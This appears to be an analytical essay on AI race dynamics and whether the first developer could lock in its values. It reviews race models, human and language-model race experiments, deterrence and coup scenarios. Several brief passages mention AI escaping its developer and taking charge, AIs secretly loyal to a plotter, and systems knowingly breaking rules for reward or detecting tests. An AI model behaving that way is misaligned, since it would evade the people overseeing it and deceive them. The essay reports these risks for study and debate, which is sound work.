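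| | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| They compete for the prize but count the whole hazard | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| They count a third of the hazard but don't compete for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total possible reduction. If he first makes the laboratories count the whole hazard, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then achieves 39% of the total. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives every advantage of speed, including a better chance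 at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

At a 25% full-speed risk of catastrophe, removing the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction in risk if done first and 20% if done second. The average is 44%, so most of the excess risk comes from the uncounted hazard. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, laboratories would use more than half their computing power for capability research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, although Gan notes that these estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff and that his figure should be higher.

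All these numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 that gives them "for the sake of example". He fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed, so his estimate attributes to the contest any part of that speed that the other forces don't explain. That would include any effect that belief in lock-in had on the assumed speed.

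Even so, the contest that fits is fairly mild. The prize is worth three times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. With Gan's numbers, commercial rewards that are far from winner-take-all still lead to a fast and very dangerous race.

### Open research, lone restraint and the White House Accord

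Gan finds that complete openness would remove both forces. If all three laboratories published their capability findings immediately, they would advance together and none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also change the timing and the danger for everyone in the same proportion, so each would face the same trade-off as under a common rule and, in the model, slow to the same pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings.

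If only one laboratory adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they expect that if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors will slow down as well, which could leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory keeps anyway, and speed up if it is less.

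A voluntary agreement does not change these incentives if it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. The companies promised internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit the pace of development.

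Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, but its audits could still reduce the risk if they led companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would offset some of the extra safety by going faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan did not model how well the audits themselves would work.

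### What a belief in lock-in would add

None of these papers models a prize that lets the winner permanently determine the long-run future, so the effect of believing in such a prize has to be inferred from their formulas. Not every part of that belief makes the race worse.

The belief's clearest effect would be to intensify the contest. In Gan's model, doubling the advantage of arriving early adds six percentage points to the risk in the basic case, but 26 points if the contest starts at half the basic case's strength. The belief therefore adds the most risk in an industry that would otherwise be moderately careful.

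Fearing a rival's lead can also make firms less likely to race. In *Racing to Ruin*, if a year of the rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at a rate of 50% instead of 25%, the average detection delay needed to sustain a race until disaster rises from 15 years to 20. Both firms lose more by racing, so they gain more by stopping together. But this reasoning works only if a firm that falls behind can still respond. If a secret lead becomes permanent before the rival discovers it, the threat of racing later no longer deters cheating.

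People who care about lock-in often care about the distant future, and this patience also favours restraint. Cutting the discount rate from 10% to 5% raises the same detection limit from 15 years to 30. The cut makes little difference in Gan's model. The hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay falls only from 8.3% to 7.9%, because almost all of the required reduction comes from the contest.

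The effect on trust may be more serious. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm with an advanced rival still earns something, so losing the lead is never worse than disaster. A rival that thought permanent defeat was worse than disaster might never stop, which would be rational by its own standards. In the example with a 60% hazard rate and a two-year detection delay, suppose each firm thought the odds were two to one that its rival held this belief. Each would then see a 33% chance that its rival was willing to stop. That is below the 38% needed, so both would race until disaster even if neither held the belief.

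## What do experiments show about stakes and caution in races?

Race models assume that developers work out which choice serves them best. Researchers have studied what people do by paying volunteers to compete in small races and contests, and by staging role-playing games about AI. None of the studies described here varies how long a loser expects to suffer, which a belief in lock-in would change.

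### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The game comes from the evolutionary models that Han and others built earlier:

- In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them one step, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. Unsafe also earns more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.
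- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average is nine.
- The player who is further ahead at the end gets 100 units, worth £2. If they are level, they split it.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser runs no such risk.

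These rules give the following average payoffs in a nine-round race if each player makes the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Player alone is Unsafe | Rival alone is Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs look like a trust dilemma. But players can also switch between rounds, and one Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one round carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

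This temptation may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% (98 people), 55.8% when it was 60% (105 people) and 56.4% when it was 90% (138 people). Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. People's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played either.

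The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, but the researchers added it later and its mix of nationalities was different. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high. Some of this increase could be because certain pairs took more risks than others throughout. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe after a rival chose Unsafe were 1.9 times as high in the main analysis. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, they were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed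 statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. This result is barely statistically significant and depends on whether the analysis includes players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead chose it again slightly more often, partly because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found the effects of rivals and position while exploring the data, after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of causation.

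The experiment doesn't show whether higher stakes cause carelessness, because the stakes were the same for everyone. If both players always choose Unsafe for nine rounds and one somehow finishes ahead, the winner has 118 units, the loser has 18, and a winner who suffers a setback has nothing. That corresponds to an enmity (e) of about 0.85. Everyone therefore played something close to a winner-take-all race, with no low-e group for comparison.

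Losing also protects a player from the risk in this game. When the maximum risk is 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe does better by choosing Safe once and Unsafe afterwards. This player loses by half a step and keeps 16.6 units, whereas choosing Unsafe throughout would earn only 6.8 on average. A company that came second in a real AI race would not be protected if the winner lost control of its system.

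### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds and the feature of the game that best predicted the player's later choices.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
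| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Being ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | The rival's last move |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | The maximum risk for two, the rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play like people. Each model also showed a narrower range of behaviour than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Opus also responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

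The models also responded when Pham and colleagues told some of them how cautious or fond of risk their company's executive was, on a six-step scale. Going from the most cautious executive to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model told that losing would be permanent might therefore change its play just because of the wording, and that change would be weak evidence of how a worried government would behave.

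It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not run that test on the seven models in the table.

### Changing the prize

Economists have studied how prizes affect risk-taking in contests unrelated to AI. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, put 237 people in Copenhagen into groups of three and asked them to imagine firing old cannons, with prizes for the longest shots. Players could pay to move their cannon forward, which represented effort and improved every shot, or to lengthen its barrel, which represented gambling and made very long and very short shots more likely. Each group competed for 360 Danish kroner, then about $61, under four ways of dividing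 the money.

| First, second and third prize | Average effort (0–30) | Average gambling (0–30) |
|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 13.8 | 3.9 |

People gambled most when the winner took everything, but they did not put in significantly more effort than under the two middle schemes. With experience, they gambled less under every scheme except winner-take-all, the only one where theory predicts that gambling is worthwhile.

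The two middle rows are especially relevant to lock-in. The difference between first and last place is 180 kroner in both, yet people gambled less when second place paid as much as first. How much people gamble therefore depends on whether a careful player can do well without winning outright, as well as on the size of the worst loss.

Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, had people design their own gambles with a fixed average result. People chose riskier gambles when the prizes were more unequal, or when there were more contestants for the same prizes. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, likewise found that people took more risk when a smaller share of them could win.

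In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), the best strategy was always to take no risk, but fewer than 10% of players followed it in the first rounds of the most competitive tournament. Players took less risk when there were fewer contestants, or when they were no longer told what the last winner had done.

Making defeat milder does not always make people more careful. In Fang and colleagues' theory, if four contestants compete for prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, moving 0.75 from the first prize to the last makes them gamble more, because coming last is less bad. If the winner takes everything, lowering every loser's payoff by the same amount has no effect, because the contestants already gamble as much as is useful to them.

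That second result would not carry over to an AI race in which recklessness can ruin everyone, because players in these contests risk only their place in the ranking and have no disaster to weigh against defeat. The experiments support the narrower claim that people take more risks when only first place is rewarded.

### Role-playing the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which teams play the United States, China and large technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Near the end of a game, a team can deploy an AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine, and the facilitator rolls dice to decide whether the AI is safe.

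In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew a good deal about the dangers. Teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly often broke down because someone cheated.

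Several teams often finished on the same final turn, so there was no single winner. Players still acted as though being first mattered enormously, which fits the idea that expecting the winner to dominate can drive a race even if nobody ends up dominant.

This is weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players tried something unusual, and wrote the paper from memory and notes. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from circles already concerned about AI risk, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences.

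The rules also encourage a race. The designers gave teams victory conditions and arranged for companies to outpace governments that don't act early. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance of winning, while a disaster has no consequences for the players outside the game. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the recklessness came from the stakes and how much from wanting a dramatic finish.

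### A direct test

A direct test of the claim would have to keep the prize and the risks the same and change only what the loser expects to suffer. Armstrong and colleagues' model would suit such a test. Two players choose their safety levels, and then a computer draws their capabilities at random between 0 and 1. If the winner's AI works, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets a fixed consolation payment. If it fails, both get nothing.

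The experimenter would assign pairs at random to different consolation payments. The model makes a definite prediction for each:

| Loser's payment | Enmity (e) | Predicted safety level | Predicted risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

If people were equally careful in all four groups, that would count against the claim, at least for small sums. If they became steadily more careless as the payment fell, even from 80 to 50, the claim would hold but the model would be wrong about where the effect begins. Two players are better than three because with three, the result could depend on whether second place paid more than last.

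A worse defeat could make a player careless because she is more afraid of losing, or because she expects a frightened rival to cut corners on safety. An experimenter could separate these effects by setting each player's consolation payment independently and telling only some players what their rival would get. Asking everyone to guess their rival's safety level before choosing their own would show whether distrust had increased.

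The effect of a loss's permanence needs to be tested separately from the effect of its size. Losers in one group could lose 60 at once, while losers in another could lose 6 in each of the next ten rounds, with no chance to recover. If both groups were equally careful beforehand, permanence would matter only because it adds to the total loss. If the second group took more risks, the prospect of being unable to recover would itself increase risk-taking.

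Students playing for a few pounds may behave differently from officials who fear for their country. Role-playing games with experienced officials could help if the organisers gave randomly chosen groups different briefings. Making defeat sound worse would reveal little in *Intelligence Rising*, because no team delayed for safety even under the existing rules. The organisers would learn more by promising some groups that the losing state would keep its independence and counting how many chose to wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have come to think that agreements protecting states' autonomy are often necessary for the best outcomes.

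## Could the first developer really lock in its values?

The belief that the first developer will fix the long-run future combines four claims: the developer will get well ahead, its lead will become a decisive strategic advantage, it will impose its values, and those values will last. The claim that they will last is more plausible than it sounds, since AI could remove several of the things that ended earlier regimes. The claim about decisive advantage is probably the weakest, because leads in AI are currently short and nuclear weapons protect even poor countries that have them from invasion.

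### Getting far enough ahead

The main reason to expect an unusually large lead is the prospect of an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, because AI agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years.

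The survey answer concerns technology as a whole, and if everyone shared in the acceleration, nobody would become dominant. MacAskill goes further in his Forethought essay on path-dependence. He expects capability to grow faster than exponentially, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. He also expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others.

Current leads are months long. Epoch AI, which combines many AI tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. No single company is alone at the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's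 AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

News reports often give the gap between the two countries as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June was 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

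We can't tell from a small percentage how long a rival needs to catch up, and it can hide large differences between skills. In July, British and American government institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

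Its successor did much better. The British AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that a Chinese model released in October matched an American one from June on three new hacking tests. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at such tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has stayed about the same since.

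The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, and mentions export controls and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on a rival's outputs). These comparisons also exclude unreleased models, so the leaders may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

What a few months are worth depends on how fast capability is growing. In Ord's model with r = 2, the same lag matters more and more as the date of infinite capability approaches:

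leader's capability / rival's capability = 1 + lag / time left before that date

| Rival's lag | Ratio a year before the date | Ratio a month before the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 5 |
| 7 months | 1.6 | 8 |
| 14 months | 2.2 | 15 |

The table shows why today's short gaps don't reassure people who believe in self-improvement. The ratio also depends heavily on whether the rival can copy. A rival that normally runs seven months behind but steals a month-old model near the end faces a ratio of about 2 instead of 8.

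In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leading company could prevent such thefts. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Even without theft, a rival can distil a model through the paid access that ordinary customers use. If extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, catching up also takes fewer resources than advancing the frontier, although AI that discovers more efficient algorithms could offset this.

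A laboratory that steals the leader's AI model for doing research still needs skill and computers to use it. With a tenth as many chips as the leader, it could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model, and it would start to fall behind again. The leader could also stop selling access to its best models, which would make it harder for rivals to train their own models on the outputs. Theft and copying make a very large lead less likely, but a leader with far more computing power might still gain one.

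It is also unclear how large a lead the first developer would need. People who favour racing often imagine a threshold beyond which an AI can dominate anyone who has a weaker one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the gap in capability between the two AIs may matter more. A developer at the 30th level of capability might dominate a rival at the 15th but not one at the 29th. A week's lead could be enough if there is a threshold, but if the gap matters, the developer would have to stay ahead, and keep its rivals from copying it, for much longer.

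### Factories, drones and nuclear weapons

A developer with a large lead would then have to turn it into power over other states. Believers expect AI to automate most labour, which would make the leader much richer and speed up its science, and they expect this wealth and science to produce better weapons. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues discuss worry that AI could leave a nuclear power defenceless by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by giving its enemy an impenetrable missile shield.

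Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think AI is rather unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. *Against racing to AGI* presents their view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A brilliant drone design is of little use until someone has built many of them, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND. A new weapon requires factories, and then an army has to learn to use it, which involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Slow factories would give other states time to notice what was coming, and a rival with more factories might field the weapon first. Slow factories wouldn't erase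 a lead by themselves, though, because a rival's may be just as slow.

Fearon's main argument is about nuclear deterrence. To invade a nuclear-armed state safely, an attacker would have to destroy its weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one survived. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

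The defender could also respond by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or putting missile submarines in a large lake. If missile defence became perfect, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country whose economy AI had made a hundred times larger still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

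Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of the other side's leaders and officers, and admits he isn't sure what anyone could do about that. He also thinks a one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a while. His argument is strongest against the idea that a lead of a few months would let one state overrun another.

It is weaker against someone who wants to control the distant future, because that might not require taking anybody's territory. Nearly all the resources a civilisation could ever use are in space. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. Nuclear-armed rivals would then be safe on Earth but have almost none of the resources in space.

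He estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. He thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. But one minute of the sun's output equals nearly 40 million years of humanity's present energy use, so the leader would first need an enormous industrial expansion. A few probes to nearby stars would need far less energy. Rivals would probably see the preparations and could threaten nuclear war to demand a share.

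### Keeping power for good

Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history (Cold Takes, *Weak point in "most important century"*). He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy", with no detailed technical report behind it, though he links to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. In 2022, Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman made a much longer argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill later summarised and extended.

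The scheme described earlier, in which an AGI enforces a constitution and stored copies of the original check its successors for drift, comes from their paper. Losing every copy would be very unlikely. If each of ten copies had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the survivors restored the others at the start of each year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in a hundred billion billion.

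MacAskill adds that the usual causes of upheaval might disappear. New inventions often upset the existing order, but a civilisation would eventually run out of important things to invent. Better forecasts would help rulers avoid mistakes. Most of the population might be AIs designed to approve of the regime, so it wouldn't need to spy on them.

A ruler wouldn't need all this on the first day. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to survive for ten years, uses those years to secure another 20, then uses the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in every period, the government has only a 35% chance of getting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves each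 time, the government has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

The risk might not fall so fast, for several reasons. Storing copies in different places protects against fires and floods but not against a flaw that every copy shares. An AI that preserved its instructions perfectly would still have to decide how they apply to situations nobody foresaw. The original AI also might not understand far more capable successors. A regime could avoid this last problem by forbidding better AI, but it would then fall behind any rivals it had.

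MacAskill's own historical example shows that a founding group's values may persist only in part. He suggests that the American founders may have fixed some liberal values for an extremely long time, since these have survived in modified but recognisable form for over 250 years. But the constitution they wrote also protected slavery, and that protection did not last.

Hanson's objection that long-lived nations still change their values has less force against a world government run by ageless AI, which would have no new generations or foreign rivals. Internal conflict is harder to rule out. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Stalin wanted to be in charge, so his copies might not agree on which of them should rule.

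The winner may also lose control of its own AI after the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even if the first AGI behaves well, a more powerful one might not.

These objections make it doubtful that any detailed set of values would survive for a million years, though a regime whose values drifted slowly could still rule a defeated state for centuries.

### Whose values would win?

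Even if the free world wins the race, as people who favour racing often say it must, the AI will obey whoever controls it, and this could be a much smaller group than a country. In a note to his chapter, Fearon cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military officer might use AI to stage a coup. The AIs could be loyal to this person openly, or secretly in a way that is hard to detect. Coups have always needed cooperative soldiers and officials, but a plotter with robot soldiers would need far fewer. Fearon says that if AI really conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

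*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, lists better surveillance and AI that successfully follows bad values as routes to a totalitarian regime. It mentions audits for secret loyalties as one remedy. An AI that escaped its developer could also end up in charge instead of a person.

The risk of a takeover from within would make winning less attractive. In the earlier worked example, an actor valued its own victory at 100, a rival's locked-in rule at 20 and disaster at 0. Suppose the actor now sees a 30% chance that its victory would end in a dictatorship as bad as the rival's. Its victory is then worth 76, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 80 to 56. MacAskill thinks people who become dictators are especially likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, so some of these outcomes could be worth less than 20.

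Lock-in could also happen without the first developer deciding the future alone. MacAskill describes two countries that agree on a treaty and, after checking each other's systems, each build their military and police AIs to obey it. Both countries would have a say in the treaty, which could last indefinitely. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers might likewise keep whatever territory they had at the time.

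Bargaining would also let people with different values get more of what they care about. If one group mainly wanted to preserve the Earth and another wanted to build as much as possible in distant galaxies, both could get nearly everything they wanted. But a defeated rival with nothing to offer would have to rely on the winner's generosity, and some groups might make threats instead of offers.

### Multiplying the doubts

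Someone can find each of the four claims fairly convincing and still think the first developer is unlikely to lock in its values. The table uses the same level of confidence for each claim, given that the earlier claims are true.

| Confidence in each claim | Confidence in all four |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

The actor in the earlier example raced once it thought lock-in was at least 46% likely. It would need about 82% confidence in each claim to reach that figure. That seems high for the claim about decisive advantage, given today's short leads and Fearon's arguments.

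But multiplying the four claims' separate probabilities can understate the chance that all four are true, because the claims tend to be true or false together. A very fast intelligence explosion would make several of them more likely by increasing the lead in capability, leaving rivals less time to respond, and giving the winner better tools for staying in power.

Suppose the explosion is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true if it is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Someone who considered the claims separately would give each a 60% chance and multiply to get a 13% chance that all four are true. The correct answer is about 33%, the average of 66% in the fast case and 1% in the slow case. If we learn that a developer has gained a large lead, we should suspect that we are in the fast case, so our confidence in the second claim should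 rise from 60% to 75%. If the second claim also turns out to be true, our confidence in the third should rise to 84%, and if the third does too, our confidence in the fourth should rise to 88%.

Some steps make others less likely. A faster intelligence explosion leaves less time to make AI safe, so the developer is more likely to lose control of it and never impose its values. Dividing a claim into steps can also mislead, because people rarely give any step a probability above 90%, and multiplying enough of these probabilities makes almost any claim look improbable.

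Even MacAskill, who takes lock-in very seriously, doesn't think this century will settle everything. He expects this century's events to reduce the variance in the future's possible value by about a third. That reduction includes the effects of human extinction and AI takeover, as well as treaties and other events that don't need a dominant first developer. The chance that one developer fixes the future by itself could therefore be much smaller than the chance that it gets fixed at all.

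### Acting on a false belief

The belief that the first developer could lock in its values can matter even if it is wrong. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect about AGI, whatever it can actually do.

A false belief in lock-in would be harder to correct than the American belief in a Soviet missile lead, which ended when officials learned how few missiles the Soviets had. Nobody can count a capability that doesn't exist yet, and if a powerful new model fails to make its developer dominant, a believer can conclude that the next one will. Racing also makes companies and governments more secretive, so they are less likely to learn that their rivals are closer behind, or less ambitious, than they thought.

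## If lock-in is possible, is racing the rational response?

A government could accept that the first AI developer will be able to fix the long-run future and still do better by not racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks not racing would be a disaster. He argued this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, which reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington.

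### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's first argument is that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons was in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a much shorter lead could matter as much with superintelligence because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. If AI improves itself fast enough, even a lead of months might be decisive. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat those as well, but Fearon and others doubt that it could.

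His argument for racing has three parts. The first is that China will race whatever the United States does. He did not think China was racing in 2024, but expected it to start once AI's progress made the stakes obvious. It could then catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms.

A Chinese victory could mean permanent tyranny. Robot police would never disobey, lie detectors would find dissenters, and a ruler with a robot army would not have to fear a coup or uprising.

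Finally, a large lead gives developers time for safety. Aschenbrenner expects the period around superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, and thinks developers may need to stop for six months during it. A country two years ahead could pause that long and stay ahead, but a country two months ahead could not. In his account, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted safety rules.

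Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two more reasons for it. AI that works as intended could cure diseases and make people much richer, so it is better to have it sooner. Safety research may also depend on having more capable models, both to study and to do some of the research. In that case, slowing AI down would slow safety research too, so waiting would achieve less than it seems.

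### National interest and the good of the world

A state might race out of self-interest, because its security depends on who wins, or for moral reasons, because its victory would be better for everyone. *Against racing to AGI* focuses on the self-interested argument because that argument assumes less. Chinese officials could use it just as well as American ones, and if it convinces both governments, both will race. The moral argument can be true of at most one side, though both may believe it is true of them.

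Aschenbrenner uses both versions. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and because free societies can correct their mistakes. This is a reason to prevent anyone, including Americans, from locking in their values. An American victory would serve his purpose only if the winners declined to use their power to lock in their own, and he admits that the temptation would be terrible.

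People who race for the world's sake also have to count the risk of extinction to everyone else. Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton said, in a remark that Katzke and Futerman quote, that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to take that chance. But Compton could hope that Nazi rule would end, and someone who expects a tyranny to last forever might reasonably disagree with him.

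### Accepting the premises and rejecting the race

Katzke and Futerman assume, as racers do, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that, if so, the dangers of racing outweigh the benefits of winning.

One danger is war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, China has as much reason to stop the American project as the United States has to finish it. It might attack data centres and chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

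- China doesn't realise what is at stake. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centres.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

If Chinese spies can copy American research, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the large lead he wants for safety is also what would most frighten a rival. He acknowledges in a footnote that states will have a big incentive to disable each other's computers before one of them gains a permanent lead.

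Loss of control is another danger. A small lead becomes decisive only if AI improves very quickly, which is also when methods of control are most likely to fail. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that today's systems sometimes knowingly break rules to get a reward and can often tell when they are being tested.

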